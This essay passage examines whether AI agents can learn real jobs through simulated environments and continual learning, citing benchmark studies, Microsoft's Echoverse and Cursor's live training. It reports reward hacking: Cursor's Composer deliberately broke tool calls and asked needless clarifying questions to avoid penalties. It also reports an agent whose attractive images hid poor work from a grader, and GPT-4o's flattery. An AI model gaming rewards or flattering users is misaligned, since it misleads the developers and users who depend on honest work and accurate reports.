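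All these studies measure savings in computing, so they are only indirect evidence about sample efficiency. They do weaken any forecast that attributes all past progress to better learning algorithms. Davidson acknowledges in the Forethought essay that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. But Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast team that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different mixtures and keeping the best. Progress from data could therefore still speed up inside a laboratory if it has suitable data to mix.

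### When there is no record to learn from

Reed argues that training on some tasks often doesn't carry over to others. He compares the training of language models for most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. His own test is *Dominion*, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. Reed thinks this is because training rewarded advice that looked good, and nobody checked whether the advice won games. He thinks most valuable work is like this, writing that "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second large round of investment), and so better sample efficiency would not be enough. But AlphaZero used neither commentary nor records of human games. It had the rules, so it could play as many games as it needed and see who won. This suggests that a lack of records prevents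 this kind of training only when a laboratory can't build something for the model to practise on. The balances in monthly accounts are easy to simulate, but it is much harder to simulate how a supplier will respond to a third email about a missing invoice.

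## Where simulated work differs from real jobs

The fidelity gap is the difference between a simulated job and the real one that makes success in the simulation a poor guide to success in the real job. One cause is that people, such as a supplier who ignores a third email, are hard to simulate. There are other causes, and some are much easier to fix than others.

### What a simulation leaves out

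A holiday cottage manager might list twenty cottages on booking sites for their owners, set prices, answer guests and arrange the cleaning. A laboratory could simulate this job with a copy of a booking site and some invented cottages and guests.

The copied software may not behave like the original. The real site might log a user out halfway through a reservation, reject a booking for a weekend that another guest has just taken, or have a button moved in an update. Engineers can fix most of these differences by comparing the copy with the real site. This takes time, but the problem doesn't seem fundamental.

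Other people are harder to simulate. A cleaner may promise to come on Friday and not show up, or a guest planning a party may say the booking is for two quiet adults. Language models can play both roles. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm that researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University built in 2024, language models play the colleagues whom the agent must message to get information. The best agent at its release completed about a quarter of the 175 tasks, though models have improved a lot since then. Developers can make simulated colleagues more lifelike by basing them on real conversations, but they have to compare them with real people to know whether they are lifelike enough.

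Goals are often unclear, and they change. An owner asks the manager to keep his cottage busy, "but not too busy", then decides in June that he wants it for himself in August. Training tasks can include some of this, as *OSWorld 2.0* does with the email that arrives partway through the expense claim. But the task writer has to decide in advance what the owner wants, while a real owner may not know until he sees the bookings.

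The job is also long, since a season lasts six months. Simulated time can run faster than real time, so the length mainly makes training more expensive, partly because the model learns very little from each long attempt.

Late consequences are a deeper problem. Suppose the manager refuses a family's refund in May, a bad review appears in June, and bookings fall in August, when the weather is also terrible. Nobody can rerun that summer with the refund paid to see whether the refusal caused the drop. A simulation can be rerun, which is an advantage, but the result depends on how strongly the developer assumed guests react to reviews. The developer has to estimate that effect from records of real seasons, and ideally from experiments in them, because better engineering can't supply it.

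Finally, real and simulated work are judged differently. In a real job, the owner decides whether to keep the manager on, while in a simulation a grader checks that the calendar contains the right bookings. Better graders can narrow this difference, but not for standards that nobody has written down. Researchers have measured this difference better than the others because they can have different judges assess the same work.

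### When maintainers review code that passed the tests

Reed's first objection to simulation is that a sealed laboratory can't easily check its own progress. As evidence, he cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in public software. He writes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

The finding matches METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench problems that people have checked. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and 47 changes written by human programmers, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the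 maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so reviewers evidently disagree with one another often. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

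Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem, even though they passed every test. The tests therefore missed some serious faults as well as matters of taste.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

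Reed goes further than METR, suggesting that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising the share of work that maintainers would accept. METR's evidence for this is weak. Acceptance rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The grader clearly passed too much work, but its scores may still have been a fair guide to which models were better.

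Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. METR found this problem in only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, but the sample was small and came from problems that people had already screened for unfair tests.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

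Two tests of wider professional work seem to have opposite results. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, which cover 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of the comparisons.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, from architecture to audio editing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

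Both tests count a tie with the human as a success, so the scoring standard probably doesn't explain much of the difference. The tasks explain it better. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* notes that GDPval used only self-contained tasks that need little tacit knowledge or context, while the freelance projects include a lot of animation, 3D modelling and design. Scale AI judged 45.6% of the early failures to be poor quality, sometimes like a child's work, and 35.7% to be incomplete. An agent that draws badly would fail such projects in a simulation too, so only part of the difference between 74% and 2.5% is due to how tests differ from real jobs.

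Success rates on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. Some of this improvement came from giving the newer agents larger budgets and having a second agent criticise each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Scale AI's table doesn't include the several models released since Fable 5, so the best rate today is probably higher. The original 2.5% is no longer a good reason to doubt that AI can do paid remote work, but even Fable 5 fell short of a professional standard on more than four-fifths of the projects.

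The newest GDPval scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first in November 2026 with an Elo rating of 1866. An Elo rating, as in chess, comes from the results of pairwise contests, and the scale gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Under the usual formula, the leader should therefore win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model:

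1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82

The contests are between models, so the rating doesn't show how often Claude Opus 5.5 would beat a professional.

The Center for AI Safety also grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person and found that the agents did no worse on the longer ones, so length may not be what makes real work hard. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. These results are consistent with the poor ones on *OSWorld 2.0*, where the agents had to remember constraints and notice new messages, because a drawing that takes a person many hours may be easier for an agent than one hour of keeping track of other people's requests.

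The most useful result for training concerns the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files in real applications, and tuned it on older models until it agreed with the human reviewers' average success rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
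| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, but its scores were far too high once the work improved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which requires skills that the agents themselves lack. A laboratory that trained on this judge's scores could end up rewarding attractive images that hide poor work, so it would need people to check the judge again with each new model.

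Even these projects leave out much of a real job. Scale AI excluded from the index any work that requires talking to clients or waiting a long time for results, such as improving a website's position in search rankings. The index therefore gives little evidence of how well agents deal with other people or with consequences that take a long time to appear.

Developers have begun to test for more of what older tests missed. Artificial Analysis describes FrontierCode as a set of coding tasks graded on whether a maintainer would merge the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of version 1.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.5%. OpenAI had instructed Astra to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary changes, and METR had expected roughly this kind of better prompting to help. On AutomationBench, which uses simulated business software, Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6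 Sol 18.1%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and neither test involves live work, but they show that scores are still rising on stricter simulations.

### How Microsoft repairs its simulations

The most detailed public account of an attempt to close the gap comes from Microsoft Research. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) describes twelve simulated environments for training agents to use a computer. Ten are rebuilt applications, including an email program, a bank, a health-records system and a site for booking places to stay. In each of the other two, agents practise using a single awkward control, such as a calendar for choosing dates.

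The team rebuilt the applications because agents can't safely practise on real ones. Every attempt would change data in somebody's account, with no way to undo it before the next attempt. In Echoverse, each attempt gets its own copy of the application's database, which the software resets afterwards.

The process starts with a few handwritten scenarios. AI agents expand them into a specification, then into a list of claims that software can check, such as that a booking form accepts a number of guests. Other agents build the application, test the claims and repair whatever fails. An environment moves on to the next stage only when at least 95% of its claims hold. The agents then write tasks using records that exist in the database, and check that a user could complete each task through the user interface.

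Grading also relies on the database. When an agent attempts a task, such as booking a cottage for four people, the software lists what changed in the database between the start and end of the attempt. A language model then compares this list with the expected change. The model isn't shown the screen or the agent's account of what it did, so an agent can't get credit just by claiming to have made a booking.

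When an agent fails, the system first checks whether the environment, the task or the grader is at fault. In the booking application, agents could not reliably set the number of guests. A person would have used the control easily, but agents left it at the default value, and every booking that depended on it failed. Repairing the control raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. In a simulated forum, repairs raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36. Without this step, training would have taught the model to avoid the broken features.

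After two rounds of work on the booking application, a model trained on it scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each version of the model in its own version of the application, on the tasks that version allowed. Some of the increase may therefore come from fairer tasks rather than a better model.

They also tested whether training in carefully built environments helps on live websites. They trained one copy of a small model on simple environments with short, separate tasks, and another on deeper ones in which early choices affected later steps. On live tasks from the recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% after training on simple environments and 85% after deeper ones. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48% before training, 48% after simple environments and 65% after deeper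 ones. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the Allrecipes differences amount to about two tasks each way. The Hugging Face result is stronger, with a gain of about six tasks out of 37.

The main experiment comes close to a direct measurement of the fidelity gap, since it tested the same agent in simulations and on live sites. Pandya and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion weights on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4:

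| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated environments, average | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager, live sites | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | 40.5% | 43.4% |

Training raised the agent's score by about 31 points in simulation, but by only 5 and 3 points in tests on the live web. Those tests didn't closely match the training, because they mostly involve looking things up on public pages, while the training concentrated on making changes inside accounts. A fairer test would use a real bank or booking site, but that would raise the same safety problem that led Microsoft to build simulations.

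More training in the same environments did not help much on live sites. As the number of training examples rose from about 6,400 to about 20,000, average scores in the simulations kept improving, but success on WebVoyager only rose from 54.8% to 55.6%, and on Online-Mind2Web it fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. These runs used a more basic connection that websites often block, so the scores are lower than those in the table. Adding more environments helped more, which fits Mechanize's emphasis on variety, though twelve environments are too few to show how far the benefit continues.

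Echoverse handles software behaviour and the grading of definite outcomes well, but makes less progress on the rest of the cottage manager's job. The simulated calendar does not advance, and the data stays fixed so that a task means the same thing on every attempt. Pandya and colleagues present this as deliberately trading some realism for control, and that trade is sensible for training. But it also means that no guest in the booking application returns the next summer, or decides not to because of a bad stay.

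### Simulation and then the road

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their developers have combined simulation with real driving for many years. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use them as an example of safety limiting how fast developers can learn from the real world. A company can't put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to find out what goes wrong, so it has to start with a few and add more as the cars become safer.

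Google began its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. By 2020 Waymo reported about 15 billion miles of simulated driving and 20 million miles on public roads, or 750 simulated miles for each real one. That year it opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix, and by 2025 it was carrying passengers in several other American cities. Waymo still needed years of driving on public roads, but simulation made each real mile more useful. When a car encountered something unusual, such as a cyclist riding against traffic, engineers could recreate the event and vary it many times.

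The comparison is probably too pessimistic for much office work. A driving mistake can kill somebody within a second, while a person can check a ledger entry later and correct it. A company can also give an AI agent real invoices and compare its entries with the human accountant's before letting it post anything. This test is cheap and nearly harmless. But some office work is closer to driving. The cottage manager can't take back a rude message to a guest. She also can't test a pricing strategy without risking the owner's income, and she has to wait months to see the result.

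Driving is also easier to simulate in some respects. Cars obey known physics, and other drivers mostly want to avoid a collision. Guests, suppliers and competitors have a much wider range of aims.

### Signals that do not exist yet

Reed's second objection, which he takes from Hayek, would apply even if engineers did everything well. Before a new cottage goes on the market, no database contains the price at which it will fill up, and future guests may not know what they would pay. Reed argues that no simulator, however intelligent, could produce that price, because the price doesn't exist until guests choose.

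He illustrates the point with *Twilight Imperium*, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game by reading strategy threads and working out his turns in advance. Within about five minutes, his plan no longer has anything to do with what the other players are doing.

This example is better evidence for the need for practice than for a limit on simulation. Reed prepared without any opponents. If he had played a few hundred games against even mediocre simulated ones, he would probably have learned to adjust his plans in response to what happened. He still would not have known what his friends were going to do, but he would have been a better player.

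Similarly, the cottage manager needs real guests to discover a fact, the right price for a new cottage this summer, but setting prices is a skill. She starts with a guess, watches how quickly the weekends fill, and adjusts. An experienced manager doesn't know the right price in advance any more than a beginner does, but she finds it sooner and loses less money on the way. An AI system could practise this skill in thousands of invented markets, each with different guests, as long as the markets varied enough that it couldn't just memorise a price.

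Hayek's point therefore rules out a perfect simulation, and an AI that leaves the data centre already knowing what every customer wants, but simulation could still teach an AI how to find out. Echoverse provides a little evidence that varied practice can teach a general skill of this kind. After a model trained on many versions of date pickers and search filters, its success rate on kinds of date picker it had never seen rose from 34.0% to 57.3%. However, date pickers, unlike customers, have no preferences and don't change their behaviour in response to earlier interactions.

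The simulated markets also have to resemble real ones. If simulated guests never leave spiteful reviews or share discount codes, the AI may learn a strategy that fails with guests who do. Developers can use past data to make the guests more realistic. Pandya and colleagues, for example, filled their booking application with listings and reviews from a public Airbnb dataset. This reduces the problem, but the records only show how people responded to the hosts of the time.

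Reed's argument is strongest where other people respond to the AI. If AI systems set the prices of half the cottages in a town, the owners of the other half will change how they set theirs, and earlier records will be a poor guide. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Even if one did, the data would become less useful as the other side changed its defences. In work like this, developers would have to keep correcting their simulations against real events.

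Nobody seems to have measured how much real experience they would need for office work. If a few hundred real seasons were enough to correct a simulator of holiday lettings, one company could probably collect them by managing some cottages itself. If it took millions of interactions across every kind of business, Reed's conclusion about wide deployment would be much harder to avoid. Even a small share of real experience can take a long time to collect. Waymo has simulated 750 miles for each real one, and the real miles still took a decade.

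## Learning on the job after deployment

An AI system working at a real firm deals with real customers and suppliers, whereas those in a simulation are made up, but this experience helps later only if it is preserved in some form. Suppose an AI assistant does a firm's monthly accounts. In March, the finance director tells it that the cleaning company always bills a month late, so it should record an estimated cost now. People use the term "continual learning" for at least four ways of getting the assistant to do the same in April without a reminder.

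### Four ways to keep a lesson

The simplest method is to leave the correction in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. The lesson lasts only as long as the session, and the main resource it uses is memory. Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. Patel's August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast puts an hour of video at about a million tokens. At that rate, an assistant that watched a screen for an eight-hour day would need about 2.6 terabytes. Newer designs can store less per token, but the total still grows with every day of work. When the window fills up, the software usually replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out the cleaning company. Patel complained in 2025 that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, often undid an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had dropped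 the reason for it.

Written notes remain available after the session ends. The assistant saves "cleaning company bills a month late" to a file, and the software adds relevant notes to the context next time. This takes little compute, and the finance director can read and correct the notes. But the software may not find the right note, and the note will be wrong if the cleaning company changes its billing. Notes also help with some tasks more than others. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents whose weights stay fixed. On some tasks, Mistral Large succeeded in none of four attempts without a memory store and three of four with one. On many others, it failed every time with or without one.

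In periodic retraining, the developer collects records of use, trains a new version of the model on them and releases it. What the model learns is stored in its weights, so it reaches every user. But each improvement requires a new version, so this is continual learning only in a loose sense. It is also slow and expensive. GitHub, for example, trains dozens of candidate models a month for the part of its Copilot programming assistant that suggests the next edit. It tests them on fixed cases, then in its own engineers' work, and tries the best on a small share of real requests. A correction from one finance director would probably have no effect among millions of other records. Feedback from many users can also teach the model the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward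 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes may have contributed.

The most ambitious approach is to change the weights during use, perhaps after every session. What the model learns then takes up no space in the context, and it could include habits that nobody can put into words. Each update needs computing power, and a firm with its own lessons needs its own stored weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the computing is a smaller problem than the effect on a released model's test results, safety reviews and outside approvals. These accumulate over time and all refer to one particular set of weights, so they are in doubt once the weights change.

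Weight updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an old skill. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so learning about late bills may make the assistant worse at payroll. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) points out that the danger grows over a series of updates, because each one applies to weights that earlier ones have changed. Developers can mix old tasks into the new training, but then they have to keep those tasks and pay to train on them again.

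### An employee who never improves

Patel came to his view of on-the-job learning by trying to automate ordinary editing. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help draft essays. He rated the models' work 5 out of 10, even though these are short, text-only tasks that they ought to be good at. That might be acceptable from a new employee, who would improve with feedback. The models did not improve, so he still paid a person to do the work.

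Patel compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on Patel's podcast that collecting enough data would automate such jobs within five years even without further progress.

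For the same reason, Patel expects very rapid change once models can learn at work. A human accountant who works a 40-hour week gains only that week's experience, but if 10,000 copies of an AI each worked the same hours and pooled their lessons perfectly, every copy would start the next week with 400,000 hours of new experience, or about 200 working years. With copies in every occupation, one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks this broadly deployed intelligence explosion could produce a superintelligence fairly quickly, without further improvement in algorithms and without AI first speeding up AI research.

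The 200 years are an upper limit. Thousands of copies would each learn that some suppliers bill late, and after the first few hundred, most of the repeats would add little. The figure also makes the large assumption that the copies' experience can be pooled perfectly. But even if 99% of the experience were redundant, the model would gain two working years of new experience every week, far faster than any person learns.

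### Is the missing ability really missing?

Greenblatt replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he agreed with much of this, including the importance of learning on the job. But he thought Patel was wrong to treat RL as a different kind of learning from what people do. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, then adjust. An AI could do the same, using other people's feedback and its own judgement. Current models do this worse than people because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for fooling that judgement, and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking.

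Patel thought that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably be enough for his own tasks, and that the model could run this training itself. Nobody had yet made that into an easy-to-use product. He also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning.

Greenblatt added that most useful tasks were limited by something other than a lack of on-the-job learning. In programming, models couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were poor at acting independently. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so this objection is weaker than it was in mid-2025. If anything, losing everything a model learned in a day is more noticeable when it can work that long without getting confused.

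Greenblatt also questioned how fast the explosion Patel described would be. He put a human brain's lifetime computing at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, roughly 3,300 times as much. An AI that learned as well as the best people from the same amount of computing would become vastly superhuman almost at once. But if learning efficiently from a few examples takes far more computing than a brain uses, the AI could take a long time to absorb the lessons from millions of jobs. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

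Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Patel had given up too early. Firms spend months or years training an employee, and a doctor's training takes over a decade, but hardly anyone had put comparable effort into preparing an AI for one role. He suggested that Patel could give the model a collection of his past edits, or have it note in the code why it made an optimisation. Mowshowitz expected the solution to look different from human learning, and would have bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both the tax task and learning on the job.

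These replies are convincing for transcripts, because Patel's editors must have produced hundreds of examples of what he wants. They are less convincing for the cleaning company, where the finance director says something once and expects the assistant to remember it and apply it sensibly, though notes can handle that case too. The hard cases fall between these two and involve judgement that takes months to develop, that nobody can write down, and that only a few people at one firm can teach.

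### Why real work is hard to practise

In an August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave a more technical explanation. He asked why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though software can usually check whether an order went through or a form arrived. He argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all practised buying the same item. Developers can build copies of websites, but no one can copy a court case, an election campaign or a new business.

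If a lawyer's AI assistant gets only one attempt at a case, GRPO has no other attempts to compare it with, so the advantage is zero whether the client wins or loses. PPO can learn from a single attempt, but one verdict is a very noisy signal of which of a thousand decisions mattered. The law or the opposing side's tactics may also have changed by the time the verdict arrives.

Patel considers the current arrangement wasteful. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30–50% of its computing to run models for users, but the models learn almost nothing from it. Deployment is where they could learn how a particular organisation works and which mistakes they tend to make there.

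David Silver of Google DeepMind and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, had made a broader version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that AI had nearly exhausted what it could learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that agents would have to learn mainly from their own actions. An agent would learn continuously over months or years instead of in short, separate sessions. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's sleep or exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of its advice. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs in formal mathematics and generated 100 million more.

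AlphaProof is good evidence that learning from experience can take a system beyond human data, but weaker evidence that this would work in jobs. AlphaProof gets immediate feedback from a proof checker and can retry a theorem any number of times, while a health adviser has neither advantage. The long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton describe are closer to real work than today's training is, and for that reason nobody has a proven way to learn from them.

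### Training on live use at Cursor

The clearest public evidence that training on real use can work comes from Cursor, a program for writing code. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so every suggestion shown produces feedback.

Cursor wanted the model to make suggestions only when they were likely to be useful. Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

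0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, so the model should make it. If the chance is 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so it should suggest nothing. The model never has to report a probability, but training pushes it towards behaving as if it had estimated one.

This kind of RL requires data from the current model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out each one and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the gain came from interrupting them less.

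Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the hardest part of a simulation is simulating the person directing the agent, and training on live use avoids this. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

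In comparisons on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for so much data. They may add up over many cycles, but they refine how the model does a job it could already do. Cursor also used simulated training heavily. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it attributes that later model to larger-scale training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods.

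Live training also produced reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when a task looked likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated grader, and that each trick works like a bug report. That is partly true, but a user may not mind a clarifying question, and Cursor discovered this trick by monitoring how often Composer made edits, so a developer who wasn't tracking that figure could have missed it.

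GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising for acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count how much of the suggested code programmers kept. For the monthly accounts, the equivalent mistake would be to reward entries that the finance director approves. She may approve a wrong entry because she is busy, and the error may not appear until the annual audit.

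Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to provide less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result. They are also looking at versions of the model for particular organisations. So far, though, their method teaches one model general lessons from millions of interactions, and one firm's accounts department would produce far too little data for it.

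### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

Patel thinks that on-policy self-distillation could extract more from a single session. A teacher and a student start as the same model, but the teacher can see everything that happened in the session and the student can't. The student attempts a task in its own way, and training makes its prediction at each step more like the teacher's. In symbols, training reduces:

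L = Σₜ D(p(· | x, y₍<t₎), q(· | c, x, y₍<t₎))

Here x is the task, y₍<t₎ is what the student has written before step t, and c is the context from the session. The student's predictions are p, the teacher's are q, and D measures how different they are.

For example, suppose the cleaning company's bill is missing in April. The teacher, with March's conversation in its context, might give a 90% probability to recording an estimate, and the student only 20%. Training raises the student's probability until it records the estimate without the conversation. This method needs no grader and gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Patel also expects it to cause less forgetting than training the model to reproduce the whole session, since most of what happens in a working day isn't worth remembering. But the student can learn only what the teacher learned from the conversation.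 If the teacher misread the finance director's remark as meaning that every supplier bills late, that mistake would also go into the weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. It measures forgetting by testing the model on every subject after each stage of training. With K stages, and R(i, k) as the score on subject k after stage i, the measure is:

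BWT = [the sum of R(K, k) − R(k, k) for k = 1 to K − 1] / (K − 1)

BWT stands for backward transfer. If a model scored 60% on its first subject and 50% on its second just after learning each, but scored 40% and 45% on them after learning a third, its backward transfer would be (−20 − 5)/2, or −12.5 points.

In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved finance scores by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology training. Keeping the weights fixed therefore doesn't prevent forgetting if new instructions displace the old ones. Only a form of self-distillation that kept the model close to its previous version finished at or above its starting scores in all three subjects.

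It was also slow to correct outdated knowledge, because staying close to the old model preserves its errors along with what it got right. Online RL methods such as GRPO adapted best to facts that had changed on Wikipedia since the model's pre-training, but their rewards relied on correct answers, which a firm's assistant usually wouldn't have. In longer chains of tasks where each action affected the next, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both beat the original model at every length, although success still fell as the chains grew. These results all come from a model much smaller than the leading ones, which may forget less.

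The study also tried a form of test-time training, in which the model briefly adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them, so nothing carries over. This method showed little steady improvement across subjects. In late 2025, Google researchers proposed a design with more lasting updates, called nested learning. Parts of the network update at different speeds, so that fast parts can pick up new information while slow ones retain older knowledge. They tested it on models of around a billion weights, so the results don't yet show that the architecture would let a model learn a job.

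Another approach gives the model control over its own updates. SEAL, introduced by MIT researchers in June 2025, writes its own training examples from new material and then trains on them. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer access rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, but its accuracy on earlier material fell as it made more updates. Georgia Tech's Synapse uses a second language model to write the training material. Inc. Russia reports that it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on questions about invented future events to 73.67%, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures such as wind speeds, and looking those up in a database still worked better. A well-designed accounting assistant would likewise learn habits by updating its weights and look up amounts in the ledger.

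In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and other universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) says that the best edit raised the model's score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions that used the researchers' second procedure. Continual learning mainly requires gains to accumulate, but these did not, because each session began from the original weights. Two weeks earlier, an MIT team had reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a larger gain by editing 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But neither experiment involved learning from work, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker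 with one another’s brains* says that Astra was fixing a known bug in a model thousands of times smaller than itself.

### What companies had released by December 2026

By then, leading laboratories' products relied mostly on notes. Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Between sessions, a scheduled process reads records of past work, looks for repeated mistakes and useful methods, and reorganises the agents' memories. It can combine lessons from several agents on a team, and developers can approve changes before they take effect.

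Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests. The agents must therefore have been completing less than about 17% of the tasks beforehand. They had often failed because of problems such as awkward file types, which are easy to describe in a note. This is good evidence that notes can remove a repeated obstacle, but Patel's saxophone example is about skills that a note can't convey.

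Of these products, the startup Trajectory's platform comes closest to training one firm's work into a model's weights. Customers connect an open model to their own software and collect feedback on its work, which the platform uses to retrain the model automatically. Inc. Russia reported in November that the company had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, and that its clients included Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo. The investment shows that people want such a product, but it is little evidence of how well the models learn.

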